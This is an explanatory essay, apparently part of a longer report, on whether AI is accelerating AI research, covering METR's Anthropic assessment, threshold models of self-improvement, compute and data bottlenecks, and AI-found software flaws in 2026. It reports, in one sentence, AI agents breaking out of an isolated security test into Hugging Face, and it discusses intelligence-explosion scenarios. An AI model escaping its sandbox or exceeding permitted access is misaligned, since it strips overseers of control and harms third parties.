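METR, whose staff saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute can still add to progress, but it can't explain why progress sped up.

This implies that everything else sped up by more than 1.9 times. Suppose that growing compute had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and went on supplying the same amount. The other half, from better algorithms and data, would have had to rise from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8 times its earlier rate, to bring the total to 1.9.

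METR's staff guess, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. If the guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

People at Anthropic mostly use the models as assistants. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put colleagues off some experiments, and that they now test many more with AI's help. Anthropic has also been adding researchers, and another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described early signs that it soon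 might.

Employees' estimates of their gains are far higher. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not necessarily speed up the company as much. The 12-fold estimate and the lower one could both be right. If AI makes 55% of the work of building a model 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes about twice as fast, since 0.45 + 0.55/12 is about 0.5.

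METR had also distrusted an earlier staff survey that pointed the other way. Anthropic cited that survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that automated research posed very little risk. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged the survey to be little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

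It is also hard to know what people mean when they say they work several times faster. Anthropic had earlier suggested a fourfold gain from its model Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a literal reading, in which losing its AI would leave the company no worse off if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

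Counts of lines of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before AI, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. A company-wide pace of about two fits an individual gain somewhat above twofold better than it fits a twelvefold gain, unless much of the work is still held up by something else.

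### A slow baseline and a late arrival

One of METR's own doubts is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case the doubling could reflect a slow baseline rather than a recent speedup.

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) turned this doubt into an alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes begun in 2024. The explanation starts from an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index from any company began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*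 estimates that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

Nostalgebraist observes that the pace of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, but not for Anthropic's until late 2025. If AI coding tools had caused a separate second acceleration, the leading models should by now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistants, since the assistants of 2024 were not good enough, so Anthropic's could be the same effect arriving late.

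The late arrival of reasoning models at Anthropic is a good explanation of late 2025, and METR partly agrees with it. It accounts less well for what METR's staff concluded about October 2026 after eleven weeks with the internal data. The public evidence cannot settle the matter. According to Brinsa, the newest unreleased models are better evidence for a trend that has stayed steeper than for a single jump, but a strengthening loop and late reasoning models both predict a steeper trend. Late reasoning models would then leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, whereas a strengthening loop would bend the line upward again. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

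A third explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that this appears to account for much of the acceleration, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. If they are right, Anthropic in 2026 looks more like Intel in its prime, where growing effort offset the growing difficulty of research.

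### Where 15% and 9% come from

In September 2026, before METR reported, Tom Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether an acceleration can continue without outside help, which is a separate question from how fast it is. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, but the calculation uses existing estimates rather than Anthropic's internal data.

They take the condition that total elasticity exceeds 1 and rearrange it into a product of three quantities that somebody could measure:

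(g_A / g_R) × ε_R,C × ε_C,A > 1

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g_R is the growth rate of total research effort from people, experiments and AI. The ratio g_A/g_R is the return to research, which was about 5 for chips. The term ε_R,C is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by one percent, and ε_C,A is the percentage rise in capability when algorithms improve by one percent.

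Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch index. They find that acceleration sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Rough figures show how a threshold of that size can arise. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and research effort threefold, both within the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The return to research is then ln 3.5 / ln 3, or 1.14. Each time efficiency doubles, ideas get harder to find, so effort must rise 1.84-fold (2^(1/1.14)) to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose too that each doubling adds 4.4 index points, a value chosen to fit the threshold rather than measured. Better models then exactly offset the added difficulty if each point raises research productivity by 15%, because 1.15^4.4 is also about 1.84.

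Cunningham and colleagues estimate the other number by comparing the gains that AI engineers report with the rise in capability since the launch of coding agents, which write, run and correct code on their own. They get a return of about 9% per point. In the example above, research effort would then grow by a factor of only 1.09^4.4, or 1.46, which is less than the 1.84 needed. Growth would slow by about a fifth with each doubling of efficiency, unless more people and chips made up the difference.

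At 9% a point, research productivity doubles every eight points, and at 15% it doubles every five. By a rule of thumb that Naam quotes, the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time also doubles every five points. So to meet the 15% threshold, research productivity must double each time task length does.

Both numbers are uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from threefold to tenfold a year, and the authors describe "vast uncertainty" in both the data and the model. The threshold also leaves out a slower loop, in which revenue from better models buys more chips. Including it would lower the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the 9% to rise, because the evidence suggests that the return has been increasing.

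### A doubling from a loop below the threshold

METR's doubling does not prove that the threshold has fallen. If 15% is the break-even return, a 9% return means that the loop gives back 0.6 of every improvement. A gain of 1 in the models brings a further 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total gain of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

So if staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of this strength can eventually raise the pace of progress to 2.5 times what those inputs would produce alone, without any self-sustaining acceleration. METR's factor of 1.9 would need a loop strength of only 0.47, and the high end of its range, a factor of 3, would need 0.67.

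This comparison probably slightly understates the strength of the loop. The full effect takes several generations of models to build up, and Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so the baseline already included part of the gain. Still, METR's result fits the September estimate fairly well. It also weakens part of the basis for that estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues worked from self-reported gains, the kind of evidence METR trusts least.

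Progress can still be fast below the threshold. A loop that gives back 0.8 multiplies the pace by 5, and one that gives back 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Progress in that region still depends on outside inputs and would slow if they stopped growing, but a person living through it would have trouble telling it from an explosion. This is a problem for the balancing claim, because diminishing returns could keep the loop below the threshold and still leave people with very little time.

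### Burtsev's reproduction number

The mathematician and AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same threshold by another route, and gets more out of it. He borrows an idea familiar from epidemics, where the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose a laboratory has a small stroke of luck and its models come out slightly better than planned. If the number for AI research is above 1, the head start grows with each generation of models. If it is below 1, the head start fades. The formula is

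R = χa / σ

The numerator is the feedback. In it, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, and χ is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives the process of building the next model. The denominator, σ, is the hardening of the frontier, or how quickly further research becomes less productive as capability rises. It has the same role as β in the research equation. With β at 0.5 and a second path worth 0.6, as in the example that gave a total elasticity of 1.1, R would be 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Both values are above 1, so the two tests agree.

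Separating χ from a shows that models can become much better researchers without the loop getting stronger. Somebody has to review what the AI produces, find the computing power to test it and build it into the next model, and losses at any of these stages lower χ. Burtsev stresses that χ does not measure autonomy. A laboratory with many people can have a high χ if they check the AI's work efficiently, while a fully automated one can have a low χ if most of its output fails evaluation.

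**Fast progress is possible without amplification.** In Burtsev's basic model, more money, compute or researchers speed up everything, including the rate at which good ideas run out, so they cancel out of R. Two laboratories could both have an R of 0.6 while one moves ten times as fast as the other, and a head start would fade in both. We can therefore infer little about R from the slope of a benchmark chart, including METR's.

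**Amplification can also begin without being noticed.** If a better model takes half a year to feed back into research, and research productivity would fall by nearly two-thirds a year without that feedback, a head start would take about 21 years to double at R = 1.05, too slowly for any benchmark to distinguish from ordinary progress. At R = 1.5, it would take a little over two years. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory also cannot multiply a head start by more than R in each cycle, however many chips it buys. At R = 1.5 and two cycles a year, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the cycle.

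A period of amplification can also end by itself. Burtsev's reference scenario sets the frontier of one research paradigm at 1 and starts capability, x, at 0. Hardening follows σ = 2 / (1 − x), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway and 10 at x = 0.8. If feedback stayed fixed at 3, R would start at 1.5, drop below 1 a third of the way to the frontier and reach 0.3 at x = 0.8. This fits the balancing claim's account of diminishing returns, in which the explosion happens but then dies down. The result depends on where the frontier is, which nobody knows. Burtsev notes that a major scientific advance could move it, much as Kurzweil thought new methods of computing would.

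**Several laboratories can push R above 1 together even if none would alone.** Companies copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so an improvement at one raises productivity at another. If two laboratories each get back 0.7 of an improvement through their own loop and another 0.4 from the other's, each is below 1 alone, but together a gain of 1 at both becomes 1.1 at both in the next round, then 1.21, and keeps growing. Burtsev handles the general case with a matrix of these numbers, whose largest eigenvalue replaces R.

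METR studied one company, and the September calibration treats AI development as a single loop, so neither approach could detect an industry that had crossed the threshold while each company remained below it. This possibility also affects the fourth and fifth opposing forces, because competition, which restrains any single AI according to the balancing claim, would here multiply improvements across the industry.

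### What AI does in a researcher's day

The sceptics' best evidence concerns χ. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because their tasks have clear right answers, while the work inside AI companies is messy. In September 2026, and in more detail in November, OpenAI published how often its models succeed at real internal research tasks of different lengths. Google has released similar figures for one period. In Naam's comparison, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for vague instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert benchmark scores into task lengths are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

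Most of that gap may come from how task length is measured. METR defines the length of a benchmark task as the time a generally skilled programmer needs to complete it, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave about a threefold overestimate at OpenAI. A constant gap also matters little for self-improvement, which depends on how fast ability grows, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up even a hundredfold shortfall in seven doublings.

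His more serious finding is that, between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could do reliably grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend or the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. If that continued, the second path in the research equation would be weaker than benchmark scores imply. However, four months is a short period, and task length is not the same as usefulness. An assistant that does short jobs well can help a researcher a great deal, for example by making it practical to run an experiment they would have skipped because it took a day to set up.

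### Figures the laboratories could publish

Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion because it rests largely on evidence that Anthropic removed. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic said it was protecting details that could speed up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". McCandlish has a point in Burtsev's terms, because published methods strengthen the links between laboratories.

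Secrecy also means that outsiders learn of an acceleration late. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not reached twofold. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

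Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for totals and growth rates, which reveal much less than methods do. Each figure would supply a missing value in the threshold formula.

| Quantity | What outsiders have now | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Human researchers | Total headcount, growing 2- to 3-fold a year | Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers |
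| Compute for experiments | Rough shares for a few companies | Spending by research area, year by year |
| Compute for running AI on research | Nothing | Spending by research area, year by year |
| Total research spending | Estimates for several companies at one point in time | Annual totals, with a price index that suits AI research |
| AI's contribution to research | Staff reports and counts of code | Share of technical advances that AI produced |

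At least at Anthropic, much of this information already exists. METR's evaluators saw the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents, according to a list of METR's sources reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. Of these, spending on agents is the one for which Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data. Naam, who doubts the acceleration, wants Anthropic to release this kind of information for the same reason as those who fear the acceleration, and cites OpenAI's internal task data as the standard to meet.

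With a few years of such figures, anyone could calculate the return per index point and compare it with the break-even value, which would need recalculating as the data improved. If the return stayed below break-even while AI did a growing share of the research, and progress slowed whenever growth in staff and compute slowed, that would be the clearest evidence for diminishing returns. A return that rose above break-even and stayed there would be evidence against them.

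## Compute and data as limits on AI research

Even an AI that could do everything a human researcher does would need chips to test its ideas and data to train its successor. If either ran short, AI research would slow down however many automated researchers a company ran. The size of the slowdown would depend on how far extra thinking could make up for the shortage.

### Substitutes and complements

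Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for too little of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. For a bakery, gas and electric ovens are substitutes, while bakers and ovens are complements, since a hundredth baker adds nothing if there is only one oven. People who expect a compute bottleneck think AI research is like the bakery with one oven, because however many ideas researchers have, they have to test them by training models, which takes chips.

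Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If K is the compute available for research, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute, research output F is

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, and economists use its limit, K^γ · L^(1−γ), instead.

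Suppose compute and labour have equal weight (γ = 0.5), and AI raises research labour 100-fold while compute stays at 1. With σ at 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98, and output does not quite double. With σ at 2, the exponent is ½, so F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5², or about 30.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
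| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 7 | About 300 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 35 | No ceiling |

Below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift, but the ceiling may be very high.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) put this formula into the research equation and imagine an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. The number of copies a company can run depends on its chips and on how efficient its algorithms are, so better algorithms mean more researchers on the same chips. They then hold the number of chips fixed and ask under what conditions progress would run away.

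- If σ is above 1, progress runs away when λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, compute takes its share, and (1−γ)λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Substitution is therefore necessary for this kind of explosion but not sufficient. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the returns to research at about 1. AI would then be right at the threshold if σ were above 1, and at half the threshold if σ were exactly 1 and compute had half the weight.

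These conditions describe long-run growth, but growth could be much faster for a time. If λ and β both equal 1 and unlimited AI labour arrived at once, the growth rate would double at σ = 0.5, and one doubling of algorithmic efficiency would return it to its old level. At σ = 0.89, the growth rate would rise about 300-fold and stay above its old level until efficiency had also risen 300-fold. If efficiency had been tripling every year beforehand, that rise in efficiency would take less than a year. AI labour will not be unlimited, so the real jump would be smaller.

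### Four companies and two opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and a lot more if compute and researchers are good substitutes. In the formula above, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each one percent rise in the ratio of wages to compute prices.

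They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They used chip rental rates as the price of compute. For research compute, they took Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute and assumed that research always used a third as much, the ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

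In the first version of the model, research depends on labour and total research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

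The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the size of the largest models rose. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run becomes five times bigger, an experiment at full size costs 2.5 times as much. In the data, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, which is how buyers treat a substitute. If the same money is counted as spending on large experiments, the share grew while the price of those experiments rose faster than wages, which is how buyers treat a complement.

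Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu say that the first has better data, but that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result. The second depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data so closely.

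Their robustness checks mostly preserve the contrast. The first version gives 1.49 for the years since 2020 and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best. But when they calculate compute prices differently, it gives 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although it falls below 1, the most important threshold in their theory. The 27 observations are too few to distinguish 0.89 from 1.

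The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. If their ability to do this stays fixed, σ does not change. But an AI that kept getting better at it would ease the bottleneck, and better thinking should help in choosing small, informative experiments.

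### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Later evidence has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They also cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model, and only 10% on final training runs. The 2025 study used a very different ratio. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but drift in the ratio over the years would.

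Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models. Over five years, these rates compound to 8-fold and 98-fold improvements. If many of the best ideas work only in very large models, a laboratory that stopped adding compute would also stop finding some of them. But companies also aim their research at the scale they use, which could explain part of the gap.

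Companies' use of their own chips suggests the opposite. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently thought the extra AI labour was worth more than the experiments it gave up. That is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. However, the share may have started very small, and the first hours of AI labour are the most valuable.

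Human labour can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, only some of which AI can do. Better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the set of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters because it removes the human bottleneck, while the first only adds to the work waiting on people. The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments or training, so it doesn't show whether compute would then become the bottleneck.

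### Data where answers are hard to check

The argument that data will run short depends on whether a machine can check an answer. In mathematics and programming, checking a solution is easier than finding one. A model can write many problems, attempt them, and provide the solutions that pass as training data for its successor. Games are similar because the score shows which moves were good. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

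Much of what an AI researcher does has no such check. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research requires skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing promising ideas and running large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and people would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

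Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI models, describes the same limit. Training models to resist hidden instructions that hijack them requires tasks designed by expert attackers, and the number of such experts available to hire is limited. He says that going too quickly produces "slop".

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives the main reply. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. An AI that found such a method could learn each new field from only a little new data. Davidson also expects money to solve much of the problem. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses use around 20% of their compute to generate their own.

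The driving example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. It shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how soon anyone will reproduce it. Reed suspects that an automated researcher would be worst at inventing a new way of learning. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite work finding that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, so the data shortage would ease as algorithms improved.

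The data argument is strong for work in the physical world and for judgements that take years to prove right or wrong. It is weaker for AI research, because much of that is code whose speed and accuracy a computer can measure in minutes. A shortage of data could therefore lead to the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, confined to tasks that a computer can check quickly. Even on Reed's account, the shortage would delay the process by several years, which would be valuable, but would not stop it.

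### Revenue that buys compute

The discussion so far has assumed fixed compute, but better AI earns money that companies spend on chips. The added compute matters most if compute and labour are complements. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, 100 times the labour gave only about twice the output. If compute also rises tenfold, output rises 18-fold, since 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/100) is 18.2. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a tenfold rise takes roughly two years.

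Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Let m be the percentage rise in a laboratory's budget when its effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises by one percent and its models improve as a result. Leaving out data, their condition comes to

core loop + m + m × (returns to research) × (compute's share of research spending) > 1

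The core loop runs directly from AI to AI research and has a strength of about 0.6. With returns to research of 1 and a compute share of two-thirds, the condition becomes 0.6 + m + 0.67m > 1, so m must be above 0.24. The m term stands for money that buys more compute for training, and the 0.67m term for money that buys more compute for research.

Existing growth rates put m close to that value. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about 13-fold a year. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models explained all of that growth, m would be about 0.4, and if they explained half, about 0.2. The loop through money could therefore push AI past a threshold that the core loop does not reach alone. This estimate is rough and assumes that each extra percent of revenue buys an extra percent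 of compute.

Coding agents can drive both loops. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes them as an enormous source of income for AI companies and the tool that speeds up their research.

The assumption that money turns smoothly into compute is the weak point. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. He thought this could hardly last, because there was not enough compute to serve the customers and the company could raise its prices only so far. When every AI company wants more chips at once, part of the extra money goes into higher chip prices.

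Capital also limits AI research. A company that spent $20 billion a year on compute and tripled its spending annually would be spending nearly $5 trillion a year after five years, about as much as the German economy produces. Cheaper chips would let it buy the same growth in compute for less, but its spending still could not triple for long. Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories' budgets come largely from investors who expect future profits. This funding can arrive faster than revenue, but it can also disappear faster if expectations change.

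Building chip factories and power plants also takes time, as Thorstad points out, and governments can restrict chip exports. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will eventually loosen these limits too, by rapidly expanding industry. That expansion would come after the software advances that made it possible. During the first years of an intelligence explosion, then, compute would probably keep growing, but more slowly than AI labour. Its supply would fall between the fixed supply in Whitfill and Wu's model and the unlimited supply that the loop through money would need.

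### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR looked for bottlenecks in its study of Anthropic. It found no evidence of significant limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to a passage quoted by The Indian Express. METR added that it was "not confident in our current assessment" because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

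This is still the best evidence available, because METR had internal data that outsiders lack. But its staff asked whether anything would prevent progress within a year at a company whose compute was still growing. A bottleneck that halved the pace of progress would not count, nor would one that took hold in the second year. Reed's delays and the limits on capital both affect progress over several years.

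The speed-up that METR measured doesn't settle the value of σ either. If AI alone has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, and compute and labour have equal weight, that gain would require 5.7 times as much research labour at σ = 0.5 and 2.6 times as much at σ = 2. Both values fit, because nobody has a trustworthy measure of how much labour AI has added. At σ = 0.5, Anthropic would already be close to the ceiling of twice its original pace, and further gains would have to come from more compute. At σ = 2, the pace would keep rising as AI improved.

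Bottleneck arguments can easily mislead about the near future. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineering work had sped up 1.6-fold but overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. Each of those steps is sound, but METR's estimate a few months later was much higher, probably because the speed-up in engineering was far larger by then.

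### Holding compute fixed

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' results. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be cheap but would reveal little. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. A tenfold increase in labour raises output 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if it is 2. Companies can't hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but they can run ten times as many AI agents, so a test with AI labour would be both cheaper and more informative.

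Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun already test, on a small scale, whether researchers can make progress without more chips. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR classified the human and AI contributions to the speedrun in April 2026. Steady gains would show that such progress is possible, but only at a scale where experiments take little compute, whereas the dispute is about the largest models.

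The decisive test would be a leading laboratory whose total compute stayed level for a year or more while the AI systems doing its research kept improving and growing in number. If algorithmic efficiency at the scale of its largest models kept growing at the same rate or faster, scarce compute would not be slowing progress. If the gains shrank no matter how many of these systems the laboratory ran, and recovered when new chips arrived, compute would be the bottleneck.

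## Software security in 2026: attackers, defenders and AI

Diminishing returns and scarce compute would slow AI down. Defence would limit the harm without slowing AI, because each new means of attack would prompt a new means of protection. Software security provided a direct test of this idea in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding weaknesses in programs. Attackers and defenders could both use that skill, and several organisations counted the results.

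A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private data. An exploit is a working method for using a flaw, and a patch is a code change that removes the flaw. Most publicly reported flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

### From Mythos Preview to 100,000 flaws

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. It said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have them first.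 According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

Some experts suspected marketing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The public evidence in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports him. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90%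 confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on finding them, and older models might have found the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and judged severity better. The largest jump was therefore in building exploits. Attackers need exploits more than defenders do, although defenders also use them to confirm that a flaw is real.

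The number of patches rose sharply over the summer. In July, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its regular update, up from 309 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google fixed 433 in an update to its Chrome browser, up from 11 a year earlier, and had found 401 of them itself. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it had meant to keep inside an isolated security test had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026). It fixed even more in October and more than 1,000 in November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

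*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck's count of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A leading association of security teams had forecast in June that the whole year would bring about 66,000. Some of the rise reflects changes in record-keeping, since *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that two large cataloguers had expanded their work and added old records. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching, but could credit only 442 of the year's recorded flaws, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

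### A steady share of a growing total

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck finds that this share has held steady. In the first half of 2026, they exploited a similar share of the flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

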